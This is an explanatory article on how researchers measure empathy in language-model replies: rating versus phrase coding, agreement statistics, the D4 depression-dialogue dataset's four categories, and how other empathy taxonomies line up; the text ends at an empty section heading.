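# Measuring empathy in language-model responses

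## What is being measured when a model's reply is scored for empathy?

Researchers measure empathy in language models by scoring the replies a model writes to people who describe distress or illness. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Many people now tell these chatbots their worries, and researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have compared the replies with those of doctors, counsellors and strangers on internet forums. Some researchers ask readers how empathic a reply seems, while others go through it phrase by phrase and record what each phrase does. Both kinds of study report results about "empathy", but they measure different things.

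Suppose a patient writes, "I haven't slept properly for a month and I keep thinking I'm letting everyone down." A model replies, "It makes sense that you feel worn out. You have kept going, and that counts. You could see a doctor this week. I hope you feel better soon." Each sentence in the reply supports the patient in a different way. A stretch of text that does one identifiable supportive thing is an empathic move, and a taxonomy is a defined list of categories for sorting these moves. The four sentences match the categories of one taxonomy, which are, in order, understanding, encouragement, suggestion and blessing (a good wish for the person's recovery or future).

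### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Felt empathy is whatever happens inside the person or model that replies. Expressed empathy is what the reply's words communicate, regardless of what the writer feels, and perceived empathy is how empathic a reader judges the reply to be. The distinction predates chatbots. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* (Bouchard, MacFarlane and colleagues, 2026) takes a version of it from Barrett-Lennard, who described a repeating cycle in which a helper senses another person's experience and communicates that understanding, and the other person may or may not take it as understanding.

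These stages can easily diverge in humans. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support by text to a model that played someone in trouble, for instance after a job loss or a relative's cancer diagnosis. Participants' scores on two standard questionnaires about how empathic they were as people explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how well they expressed empathy. Their impressions of their own conversations predicted it hardly any better. About 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the model that scored the transcripts put 9% at that level. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which penalized unsolicited advice and talking about oneself, so a participant who cared a great deal but showed it by giving advice would have scored badly. Even so,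 the result makes it hard to infer a writer's feelings from the text.

Expressed and perceived empathy also differ. Bouchard and colleagues gave 198 women, online survey workers standing in for patients, two scenarios from genetic counselling, each with five replies written by real counsellors, and asked which reply best conveyed understanding. Every reply was chosen by at least one woman. Replies containing "I'm sorry" drew about 45% of the choices, yet only about a fifth of the women who picked them gave sympathy as the reason. Labelling experiments, summarised in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), show the difference more clearly. Readers find the same reply less empathic when they are told that an AI wrote it, whoever actually wrote it.

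Research on text mostly measures expressed and perceived empathy rather than felt empathy, for a practical reason. Psychologists usually measure a person's empathy by asking whether they agree with first-person statements, for example about being upset when someone is treated disrespectfully. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENSE-7* that nobody can meaningfully interview an AI system about its "trait empathy" in this way. A model would produce an answer, but that answer would be more generated text, and it would still be unclear whether any felt empathy lay behind it.

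Researchers differ on how much to say about whether a model has empathy. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) states that AI does not and cannot have empathy, then studies readers' perceptions. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) declines to assess the matter, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a model feels from the question of whether its reply reads as caring. Research on models' internals has not settled whether they feel, either. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines internal representations of emotion concepts in the company's own models. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026)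 notes that the conclusion that Claude has "functional emotions" is not a claim that Claude feels them. A coder would label "It makes sense that you feel worn out" the same way whether or not the model feels anything, so the studies can go ahead with the question open.

### Cognitive, affective and motivational empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three components. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person thinks or feels. It does not require being in a similar emotional state, according to *The validation of a Mandarin version of the Empathy Components Questionnaire*. Affective empathy is sharing another person's emotion, generally while staying aware that the emotion is the other person's. Someone can share a feeling without understanding why the other person has it. Motivational empathy is concern for the other person and a willingness to help.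 A friend who hears about the month of bad nights and offers to come round and cook is showing motivational empathy.

Van Duijn and colleagues observe that a reply can do well on one component and badly on another, which is one reason to score the components separately. "You are exhausted and you feel guilty" describes the patient's feelings accurately but has no warmth. "Sending you so much love, work can be awful" is warm, but the patient never mentioned work.

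All three components describe states of mind, so a researcher who has only text must decide which words are signs of which state, and different teams decide differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues listed ten "tactics" and then assigned each to a component. They put advice under motivational empathy because concern leads people to help. In the coaching experiment, Kumar and colleagues placed unsolicited advice outside all three components, in a fourth group they labelled "misattuned". So "You could see a doctor this week" might raise a reply's empathy score in one study and lower it in another. Suh and colleagues redefined the affective component. They count a model as showing affective understanding if the user perceives that it has correctly identified their emotions, regardless of whether the model shares them. This definition is sensible for software, but it brings "affective" much closer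 to what others call cognitive.

Ordinary users have their own definitions of empathy. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users, who described empathy in terms of understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Most considered resonating and caring essential to human empathy but absent from AI empathy. The sample is small and includes only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot. But if other readers think similarly, someone who gives a model's reply five out of five for empathy may mean that it understood the problem and was useful.

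### Rating a reply and coding its moves

Methods fall into two families. The first is rating, in which a reader gives the whole reply a number. Lee and colleagues, for example, used a scale from 1 for "not empathic" to 5 for "very empathic". Rating is quick and is the usual method in medicine. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 comparisons and found that 14 relied on unvalidated measures, most often a single question. Raters also judged slightly different qualities: how "empathetic or friendly" the response was in one study, "empathy or bedside manner" in another, and compassion in a third. In all 15 the raters were observers, so the scores measure how a reply looked to someone who had not asked for help.

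Coding means labelling each sentence or phrase with a category from a taxonomy. Human coders can do it, and so can a model judge, which is a language model prompted to label or score replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues' published codebook is detailed enough to apply to the example.

| Phrase in the reply | Move | Component assigned to the move |
|---|---|---|
| "It makes sense that" | Validation | Affective |
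| "you feel worn out" | Paraphrasing | Cognitive |
| "You have kept going, and that counts." | Empowerment | Affective |
| "You could see a doctor this week." | Advice | Motivational |
| "I hope you feel better soon." | Emotional expression | Affective |

Validation is telling a person that a feeling is understandable or legitimate, and paraphrasing is restating what the person said to show that it was understood. Under the codebook, coders split the first sentence between the two. The second sentence is harder to code. It fits empowerment, which covers recognizing someone's effort, but the patient never claimed to have kept going, and a coder could argue for reappraisal, which is offering a new way to see the situation. The closing wish has no category of its own, so coders group it with expressions of the writer's feelings.

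The same team also collected ratings, so the two methods can be compared. Their first study had 290 replies by people with psychology degrees and 303 by three models, all to posts from the forum site Reddit. Readers gave the human replies an average of 3.71 out of 5 and the three models between 4.14 and 4.20. The coding found that 17.2% of the human replies and none of the models' replies disclosed a personal experience, a difference the ratings could not show. However, the coding only lists the moves in a reply and does not measure whether they were welcome or well put.

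Some instruments fall between the families. One set of questions in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asks for ratings of one move at a time over the whole conversation. For example, "To what extent did the supporter validate their partner's emotions?" is answered on a five-point scale.

Every study also has to choose a unit of analysis. If the unit is the whole reply, the example is recorded only as containing advice, just like a reply that is nothing but advice. Advice makes up a quarter of the example when counted by sentence and a fifth when counted by phrase. Gueorguieva and colleagues merge consecutive instances of the same move, so six tips in a row count as one piece of advice. This suits their interest in the order of moves but would understate how much of a reply is advice. The unit can also be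 a whole conversation. Suh and colleagues had 109 office workers rate their own conversations with models both turn by turn and overall, and a single poor turn was associated with a markedly lower overall rating, a pattern that averaging the turn ratings could hide.

### F1, Cohen's kappa and the standardised mean difference

Three statistics recur in this literature. F1 measures how well a classifier, such as a model judge, reproduces a set of labels that researchers treat as correct. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

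F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If human coders mark 20 of 100 sentences as advice, and a model judge marks 25, including 15 of the coders' 20, the judge's precision is 15/25, or 0.60, its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy is higher, at 85 of the 100 sentences, but a judge that never used the label would still be right on 80 and have an F1 of 0. Gueorguieva and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.70 for their automatic tagger, calculated over tokens (words or pieces of words), so a tagger that finds the right move but starts the phrase a few words late gets a lower score.

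Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders when neither has the status of an answer key. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the judge treated as a second coder on the same 100 sentences, observed agreement is 0.85. If the coders applied the label "advice" at random, one to 20% of sentences and the other to 25%, they would both choose it 5% of the time and both withhold it 60% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is the agreement above chance, 0.20, divided by the maximum possible above chance, 0.35, which gives 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. At the same observed agreement, kappa is lower for rare moves. If the coders had marked only 10 and 9 sentences and overlapped on 2, they would still agree on 85 of the 100, but kappa would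 be 0.13.

For scales such as 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. By a common convention, values from 0.20 to 0.40 indicate "fair" agreement, 0.40 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, and anything higher "substantial" agreement. In their 2025 study of judges, Kumar and colleagues call such bands arbitrary and compare each value with the agreement trained experts reach on the same question. Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works with more than two coders.

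The standardised mean difference, often written d, applies to ratings. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If models' replies average 4.2 and clinicians' replies 3.6, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.8, then d is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Assuming bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen clinician reply about 70% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation lets reviewers pool studies that used different scales. Howcroft and colleagues combined 13 such studies into one figure, 0.87, which they translate as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. But the division also makes d depend on how much the scores vary. The same gap of 0.6 points gives a d of 1.2 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and a d of 0.5 if it is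 1.2, so a large d can come from a modest gap on the scale that readers used.

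## Where do understanding, encouragement, suggestion and blessing come from?

The four categories come from *D4* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a paper that introduced a dataset of 1,339 simulated consultations in Chinese between doctors and people who might have depression. The team, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wanted to train a chatbot to screen for depression. Earlier screening chatbots generally asked a fixed list of questions and matched each answer to an option on a scale. A psychiatrist asks about the same symptoms in conversation and offers comfort along the way, which helps patients open up. The team was therefore interested in empathy for practical reasons, and their long paper on diagnosis covers the four categories in one short paragraph.

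### How the team made the dialogues

Real consultations are confidential, so the team made substitutes in three phases. In the first phase, a chatbot in the messaging app WeChat asked volunteers fixed questions about mood, sleep, appetite, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms, following the psychiatric diagnostic manuals ICD-11 and DSM-5. Each volunteer's answers, age, gender, marital status and occupation made up a patient "portrait". The team collected 478 portraits and estimated that 264 showed no depression, 49 mild depression, 95 moderate and 70 severe. Sixty-eight volunteers reported that a clinic had diagnosed them with depression, and 53 of them were in a depressive episode at the time.

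In the second phase, paid workers acted out consultations from the portraits, 127 of them as patients and 74 as doctors. Most of the acting patients did not have depression, so the team gave them explanations of each symptom and some real patients' accounts of how they felt, and asked them to imagine life events that would fit the portrait. The acting doctors had to cover 41 items in their own words. The team compiled these items from the manuals and from conversations that psychiatrists and psychotherapists had held with real patients. It also told the acting doctors to offer feedback, such as empathy or comforting words, when patients described their experiences. The dialogues therefore contain a lot of empathy partly because the team asked for it, and the wording reflects how trained workers thought a kind doctor would talk.

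In the third phase, psychiatrists and psychotherapists reviewed the conversations, scored the acting, and wrote a diagnosis and a symptom summary for each one. The team kept 1,339 of 4,428 conversations, or 30%. Most of the others were lost for reasons other than the clinicians' screening. According to the appendix, which starts from a slightly different total of 4,457, workers never finished 961 conversations, another 1,814 fell short of minimum lengths or ratings, and the clinicians' screening removed 342. Psychiatrists also influenced the second group, because they supplied some of the ratings, while the actors supplied the rest by rating each other. Only long conversations passed the filter. They average 21.6 turns, far more than in most datasets for training chatbots.

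### Empathy as a topic

During each conversation, the acting doctors tagged their own utterances by topic. Nine of the ten tags cover things a doctor might ask about: mood, interest, mental status, sleep, appetite, physical symptoms, social function, suicidal tendency, and screening for matters such as mania or family history. The tenth, empathy (in Chinese, "empathy and comfort"), describes what the doctor is doing for the patient. Yao and colleagues included it because they consider empathy an essential part of clinical practice. It also suited their plan to train chatbot models that first choose a topic and then write a reply on it. Without this tag, the models could not have chosen comfort as a topic.

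Empathy made up 23.1% of the topic distribution, while the seven symptom topics, from mood to social function, made up 63.2% combined. Empathy was the most frequent single topic at every level of depression severity, from none to severe. Mental status was second in every group except the severe one, where suicidal tendency was second.

These figures are rough, though they do show that the acting doctors comforted people often. Questions about symptoms are split among many tags while every kind of comfort shares one, which makes empathy more likely to rank first. The 23.1% is a share of tags, not of words or sentences. In a sample conversation the team published, a question about both sleep and appetite has only the appetite tag, so an utterance that reassured the patient and then asked about sleep could presumably have received either tag. Each acting doctor tagged their own speech, and the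 team reports no second tagger, so it is unknown how often another person would have chosen the same tags.

In the same conversation, a single "empathy" tag covers a diagnosis, encouragement, reassurance and a referral. A student in his final year says that nothing interests him any more and that he is anxious about an entrance exam. The doctor uses the tag once, for the closing turn. In that turn the doctor tells the student that he has clear symptoms of depression, credits him with persisting in his studies and seeking help, adds that his condition is not very serious, and recommends a specialist hospital.

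### Four categories from word patterns

Yao and colleagues examined the wording of the empathic utterances to see what the tag covered. They observed that the expressions fell mainly into four groups, each with its own typical phrases. The sentences from the reply to the sleepless patient each match a different group.

| Category | Typical wording in the dialogues | Purpose | Sentence in the example reply |
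|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "will understand", "is normal" | Express understanding of the patient's situation | "It makes sense that you feel worn out." |
| Encouragement | "is valuable" | Help the patient regain confidence | "You have kept going, and that counts." |
| Suggestion | "you can try" | Encourage the patient to make changes | "You could see a doctor this week." |
| Blessing | "you will get well soon" | Wish the patient well | "I hope you feel better soon." |

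The example is easier to code with these four categories than with the ten-tactic codebook, mostly because the categories are broad. "Understanding" covers both "I understand" and "that is normal", although only the second is validation, so a coder would not record that difference.

Other sentences are harder to categorize. Yao and colleagues list "don't worry" as a characteristic phrase of the empathy tag, and it could be encouragement, a suggestion, or a way of calling the problem normal. Telling the student that his condition is not very serious is reassurance, which has no category of its own. Even the blessing is ambiguous in the English version of the paper, because "you will get well soon" is a prediction, while a later example, "Hope you get well soon!", is a wish.

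A coder would need rules to settle such cases, and there are none. The four categories are an observation about recurring words, not a coding scheme with definitions and instructions, and Yao and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They cite no earlier taxonomy as the basis for the division. In the text and appendix, they report neither the number of utterances in each category nor any agreement between annotators. A chart in the appendix shows the vocabulary of empathy, but there is no table of counts. The word "mainly" also allows for an unknown number of utterances that fit none of the four. Outsiders who want to count for themselves must sign an agreement to get the dialogues, according to the laboratory's page, X-LANCE's *What is D4?*. The agreement limits the data to research and forbids sharing any part of it.

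The closest thing to a count comes from an overlapping team's paper, *Towards Reliable and Empathetic Depression-Diagnosis-Oriented Chats* (Lan, Ming and colleagues, 2024). The team relabelled the D4 dialogues with categories from helping skills theory, a framework for training counsellors. Trained annotators labelled a third of the dialogues, and a classifier trained on their labels did the rest, with an F1 of about 0.78 on the non-symptom labels. The relabelled dialogues contain 2,597 suggestions, 1,973 affirmations (positive recognition of the patient), 1,145 reflections (showing understanding of the patient's emotions) and 55 self-disclosures.

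If affirmation roughly matches encouragement and reflection matches understanding, suggestions make up 45% of these moves and understanding only 20%. The match is loose and the classifier makes mistakes, but the gap is large enough that the acting doctors probably advised much more than they expressed understanding. It is less clear whether all that advice should count as empathy. Lan and colleagues describe suggestions as an empathy strategy in their text, but in their full list of labels they put suggestions under "seek help", separate from "show empathy".

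The new list has no label for blessing, and Lan and colleagues do not explain how they relabelled the good wishes. Some may now fall under the label for starting and ending a conversation, since a wish for recovery often serves as a goodbye. The team, which included D4's first author, was able to relabel the same dialogues two years later without blessing, which suggests that the category is not essential.

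### What the 2022 models could do

Yao and colleagues then trained several models on the dialogues. The main one, a Chinese model called CPT, had 121 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than current chatbots have. The results are dated, but they still matter here because the four categories reappear in them, along with two conclusions about the empathy of the models' replies.

One task was to predict the topic of the doctor's next utterance from the conversation so far. For this the team merged the topics into five groups. BART, another of the models, had F1 scores of 0.69 for behaviour (sleep, appetite and physical symptoms), 0.63 for core symptoms such as mood and interest, 0.49 for suicide, 0.35 for screening and 0.24 for empathy. The team concluded that timing empathy properly remained difficult for models.

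That conclusion is plausible, but the score only measures whether the model's choice matches what one actor did next. When a patient says that the last month has been miserable, one good doctor might offer comfort and another might ask about sleep, but a model is marked wrong if its choice differs from the actor's. Symptom questions are more predictable because the actors had a list to get through. The team did not test how well another person could predict the actor's empathetic responses, so it is impossible to tell how far 0.24 is from the best achievable score.

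The way the training data was labeled makes the number even harder to interpret. When a doctor sent several sentences in one turn, the team used the last topic as the label. A turn that began with comfort and ended with a question about appetite would therefore have been labeled as appetite, and the model would have had to learn when empathy occurs from data that left many instances of it unlabeled.

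Timing was only part of the problem. When the team gave CPT the correct topic instead of letting it choose, the overlap in word pairs between its replies and the actors' replies (a measure called BLEU-2) rose from 29.4% to 37.5%, so supplying the topic helped. But in one published example, a correctly timed reply still went badly wrong. A patient preparing for the college entrance exam mentions a past suicide attempt that their parents do not know about. The acting doctor urges the patient to seek professional help if the thoughts come back. CPT, given "empathy" as the topic, produced a sentence about understanding the patient's feelings, followed by garbled Chinese that the paper translates as "so can we try to hurt ourselves?"

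The garbled part looks like a failed attempt to ask whether the patient had thought about self-harm. Yao and colleagues present the example as evidence that the correct topic leads to more reliable and secure replies. BART's reply fits that description, since it recommends professional help, but CPT's does not. A coder looking only for the four categories would still find a clear example of understanding in CPT's reply.

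### Eighteen wins and thirteen losses

The team also compared CPT with a rule-based chatbot that asked fixed questions and recognised answers by matching patterns in the text. Evaluators chatted with both in random order while playing the patient described in a portrait, then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on four qualities. On each quality, CPT won more comparisons than it lost.

| Quality | CPT won | CPT lost | Two-sided sign test, p |
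|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 19 | 14 | 0.49 |
| Comforting | 18 | 13 | 0.47 |
| Doctor-likeness | 17 | 14 | 0.72 |
| Engagingness | 20 | 11 | 0.15 |

The p-values in the last column are not in the paper, but anyone can calculate them from the wins and losses. A sign test ignores ties and asks how surprising the split would be if each remaining comparison were the toss of a fair coin. For comforting there are 31 tosses. The chance of 18 or more heads is about 0.237, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is twice that:

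p = 2 × P(at least 18 heads in 31 tosses) ≈ 0.47

So two equally comforting chatbots would produce a gap this large nearly half the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real, and that would have required a split of 22 to 9. The paper's table marks all four of CPT's win counts with a dagger, which the note underneath defines as p below 0.5. A reader used to such tables would take the dagger for the usual sign of a significant result. A second symbol stands for p below 0.05, and none of the results has it. The paper does not name the test it used. It cannot have been a two-sided sign test, because the p-value for doctor-likeness would then not have been below 0.5.

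CPT may still have been more comforting, but the test was too small to distinguish a useful improvement from none. With so few comparisons, CPT's true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to about 75%. The sign test may also overstate the evidence, because it assumes that the comparisons were independent and the paper does not state how many people made them. The opponent was also weak, a program built around fixed questions. More recent work handles these comparisons better. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), for instance, names its test, a two-sided exact sign test, and applies it to the judgements of psychiatrists who did not know which of two models had conducted each consultation.

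### Was the model's empathy diverse, and was it appropriate?

Yao and colleagues concluded that their model could generate diverse expressions of empathy but was not yet effective enough at generating appropriate ones. These conclusions are compatible, since a model can produce many kind phrases and use them at the wrong moment, but they are not equally well supported.

The evidence for diversity is a list of seven sentences from the human evaluation, sorted into the four categories. The examples of understanding are "I could understand you" and "I could understand your feelings". The examples of encouragement are "Everyone has their own value" and a similar sentence about everyone's characteristics. The one suggestion is to seek professional help soon, and the blessings are "Wish you a happy life!" and "Hope you get well soon!" The list shows that the model produced each kind of sentence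 at least once, but not how often or whether any single patient received more than one kind, because the team picked the examples and gave no counts. Most of the sentences would suit any patient.

The few available numbers suggest the opposite. Yao and colleagues measured the variety of wording across all the models' replies as the share of word pairs that were distinct. CPT scored 0.06, near the bottom of a range from 0.04 to 0.29. That measure covers questions about sleep as well as comfort, so it is weak evidence about empathy. In a later, more direct test, Lan and colleagues found an empathic move in 6.0% of the replies from a model trained in the D4 manner, compared with 32.4% of the acting doctors' replies in the same test set. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, coded a D4-trained chatbot's conversations for suggestion,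 understanding and encouragement, and found none of the three.

A sample conversation with CPT, played from the final-year student's portrait, is consistent with this. The student describes feeling useless and increasingly withdrawn, and the chatbot's next question is whether he feels like a burden to others. Only one of its 19 turns has the empathy tag, near the end, where it recommends a hospital and tells him not to put too much pressure on himself. The human doctor's version of the same consultation also has only one such turn.

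The conclusion about appropriateness has better support, from the low F1 for empathy and from replies like the one to the patient who had attempted suicide. But nobody in the study rated whether individual empathic replies were appropriate. The F1 reflects disagreement with an actor about when to show empathy, the example is a single case, and the evaluators scored how comforting a whole conversation was. The team was probably right about its own models, but it didn't measure how often their empathic replies were inappropriate.

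### Acted dialogues, one language, one disorder

Yao and colleagues write that the dataset cannot reproduce how actual patients and doctors express themselves, and they advise against using the acted patients' text to classify depression. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) nevertheless includes a similar test, in which models read D4 dialogues and rate the patient's depression and suicide risk. The acting is at least as much of a problem for studying empathy. An acting patient who is not depressed has no distress that a phrase like "everyone has their own value" could relieve or aggravate, so the dialogues can show which phrases people use but not which ones help.

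The team also warns that the dialogues reflect Chinese culture and habits of expression and may not work when translated directly. The same caution applies to the categories, especially blessing, because they came from Chinese wording.

Finally, every consultation in D4 is about possible depression. *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same laboratory, classes D4 as a single-disorder resource and cites a Dutch study in which 67% of people with a primary depressive disorder also had a current anxiety disorder. Other illnesses could change the list of moves as well as the symptoms. A doctor can reasonably tell many people with depression "You will get well soon", but could not honestly say it to someone with terminal cancer.

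## What other lists of empathic moves exist, and how do they line up?

Yao and colleagues found their four categories in acted Chinese consultations about depression. Other teams have built lists from small talk between Americans, posts on support forums and answers in a counselling column, mostly to train chatbots or label large amounts of text automatically. The lists overlap a good deal. They differ most on advice, good wishes and questions, so the same reply can look more or less empathic depending on which list a researcher uses.

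### Lists built from conversations and counselling manuals

Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, based their list on everyday chat. They used EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of 24,856 short text conversations in which one American crowdworker describes an emotional situation and another is instructed to respond with empathy. They drew 20 conversations for each of eight basic emotions, and an expert labelled the intent of every sentence in the listener's turns. Merging similar labels left 15 intents for 521 sentences.

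| Intent | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 24.38% | "What are you looking forward to?" |
| Acknowledging | 22.46% | "That sounds like double good news." |
| Agreeing | 9.60% | "That's a great feeling, I agree!" |
| Consoling | 7.87% | "I hope he gets the help he needs." |
| Encouraging | 5.37% | "Hopefully you will catch those great deals!" |
| Sympathizing | 5.37% | "So sorry to hear that." |
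| Wishing | 4.41% | "Hey congratulations to you!" |
| Suggesting | 4.03% | "Maybe you two should go to the pet store" |
| Sharing own thoughts or opinion | 4.03% | "I would love to have a boy too" |
| Sharing or relating to own experience | 3.84% | "I had a friend who went through the same thing." |
| Advising | 2.69% | "Don't take too much money with you." |
| Expressing care or concern | 2.30% | "I hope the surgery went successfully" |
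| Expressing relief | 1.53% | "I am glad you were okay." |
| Disapproving | 1.15% | "But America is so great now!" |
| Appreciating | 0.95% | "You are very trusting." |

The list includes disapproving because it describes what listeners did, whether or not it comforted anyone. The eight emotions included joy and anticipation as well as sadness and fear, so many of the sentences respond to good news. Welivita and Pu do not define the difference between suggesting and advising. Judging from the examples, the difference seems to be tone, with suggestions using "maybe" and advice phrased as an instruction.

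Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, took their categories from helping skills theory, the counsellor-training framework that Lan and colleagues later used to relabel D4. Its author, Clara Hill, describes three stages of helping: exploration, insight and action. The team replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's behaviour is risky for an inexperienced helper. They also left out skills such as challenging a person's irrational beliefs. Seven strategies remained:

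- question
- restatement or paraphrasing
- reflection of feelings
- self-disclosure
- affirmation and reassurance
- providing suggestions
- information

An eighth label, "others", covers pleasantries and any remaining kind of support.

The team then trained crowdworkers as supporters (425 of 5,449 applicants passed) and had them chat with people who described their own problems. Supporters chose a strategy from the list before writing each message, so the labels in the resulting dataset, ESConv, mostly record what the supporter meant to do, although reviewers later corrected some. Of the 14,855 supporter messages, 20.9% are questions, 16.1% affirmation and reassurance, and 15.6% suggestions. "Others" accounts for 18.1%, a large share for a leftover category. *ESCoT* (2024) extends the list to 14 by adding six more of Hill's skills, including summarizing, imagery and homework assignments.

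*PsyQA* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021), from an overlapping team, applies the same theory to a different kind of text: answers of about 500 characters that volunteers and counsellors post to anonymous questions on Yixinli, a Chinese mental health platform. Nine trained workers labelled 4,012 highly voted answers, marking spans of one or more consecutive sentences. They used six strategies: information, direct guidance, approval and reassurance, restatement, interpretation and self-disclosure. They labelled spans that fitted none of these "others". There is no category for questions, perhaps because someone who posts a single long answer has little use for them.

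Approval and reassurance makes up about 12% of the labelled spans in PsyQA but only about 3% of the text, estimated by multiplying the number of spans by their average length. Its spans average 22 characters, compared with 88 for direct guidance and 128 for interpretation.

### Lists built from theories of empathy

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, a framework for measuring empathy in single written replies on support forums. The team worked with clinical psychologists to adapt existing scales from psychology, which were mostly meant for long conversations and for face-to-face therapy, where tone of voice helps. EPITOME has three "mechanisms", and coders grade each one as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2) over the whole reply. The examples below all answer a post by someone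 who is about to have an anxiety attack.

| Mechanism | What it covers | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | The writer's warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Interest in feelings and experiences the person has not stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

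Strength here means being specific. In a strong emotional reaction, the replier names their own emotion. In a strong interpretation, they name the poster's feeling or describe a similar experience of their own. Eight trained crowdworkers coded 10,143 pairs of posts and replies and highlighted the words that justified each grade. They found an emotional reaction in 44% of the replies, an interpretation in 29% and an exploration in 24%. About 86% of the emotional reactions were weak, whereas 90% of the interpretations were strong, so grading the strength of interpretations adds little information.

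Gueorguieva and colleagues based their first codebook on research on empathy, social support and active listening, and three raters revised it over several rounds of coding replies to Reddit posts. They wanted categories that a reader could point to in the text, so they broke "active listening", which was too abstract, into behaviours such as paraphrasing and asking questions. The final codebook has ten tactics, which apply to phrases.

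| Tactic | What it covers | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | The writer's own feelings, reactions, opinions or hopes | Affective |
| Empowerment | Praise for the person's strength, worth, ability or effort | Affective |
| Validation | Acknowledging, normalizing or affirming the person's feelings | Affective |
| Information | Facts, explanations or outside resources | Cognitive |
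| Paraphrasing | Restating or interpreting what the person said | Cognitive |
| Reappraisal | A new way to see the situation | Cognitive |
| Self-disclosure | The writer's own experiences or background | Cognitive |
| Advice | An action the person could take | Motivational |
| Assistance | An offer of the writer's own help or contacts | Motivational |
| Questioning | Requests for information, clarification or reflection | Motivational |

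The team assigned the tactics to the three components of empathy only after deriving them, so the last column is much less certain than the other two. For example, giving someone a helpline's number counts as information, which is classed as cognitive empathy, while suggesting that they call a helpline counts as advice, which is classed as motivational. Sharma and colleagues class questions about feelings as cognitive, but Gueorguieva and colleagues class them as motivational.

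SENSE-7, the taxonomy of Suh and colleagues, consists of qualities that a user rates. The team collected concepts from existing scales and from research on empathic machines, and two of the authors grouped them by similarity. They then reworded each concept as something a user could observe in an AI system's behaviour. Affective understanding and cognitive understanding cover whether the system recognizes the user's emotions and point of view. The other five dimensions come under motivational empathy:

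- **Response appropriateness** is adapting to the user, including knowing when to give advice.
- **Prosocial expression** is showing concern and a desire to help.
- **Interest** is showing curiosity and attention.
- **Contextual understanding** is taking account of the user's circumstances, such as their history or culture.
- **Relational continuity** is recalling and using details from earlier exchanges.

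Users rated every reply in their own conversations on each dimension, from "very poor" to "very good", or marked the dimension as not applicable. They considered empathy applicable to only 45.9% of the 6,997 turns. Most coding schemes don't record whether empathy is applicable, since coders look for empathic moves whether or not the person wanted any.

### The lists beside D4's four categories

The table below matches the lists by their published definitions and examples. Several matches are loose, and the last two rows show moves that have no category in D4.

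| D4 category | 15 intents | EPITOME | ESConv | PsyQA | Ten tactics | SENSE-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Acknowledging; agreeing | Interpretations | Reflection of feelings; restatement or paraphrasing | Restatement; some approval and reassurance | Validation; paraphrasing | Affective and cognitive understanding |
| Encouragement | Appreciating; some encouraging and consoling | Emotional reactions, at most | Affirmation and reassurance | Approval and reassurance | Empowerment | Prosocial expression |
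| Suggestion | Suggesting; advising | None | Providing suggestions | Direct guidance | Advice | Response appropriateness |
| Blessing | Consoling; wishing | Emotional reactions (weak) | Others; some affirmation and reassurance | Approval and reassurance | Emotional expression; some reappraisal and empowerment | Prosocial expression |
| None (questions) | Questioning | Explorations | Question | None | Questioning | Interest |
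| None (own experience) | Sharing or relating to own experience | Interpretations (strong) | Self-disclosure | Self-disclosure | Self-disclosure | None |

Published percentages for similarly named moves are often not comparable, because the lists define the moves differently. An interpretation in EPITOME shows that the writer has understood the person, but in PsyQA it offers a meaning or explanation the person had not expressed, which is closer to reappraisal. "Encouraging" in Welivita and Pu's list mostly means hoping that something pleasant will go well, whereas encouragement in D4 is meant to restore a patient's confidence.

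### One reply under each scheme

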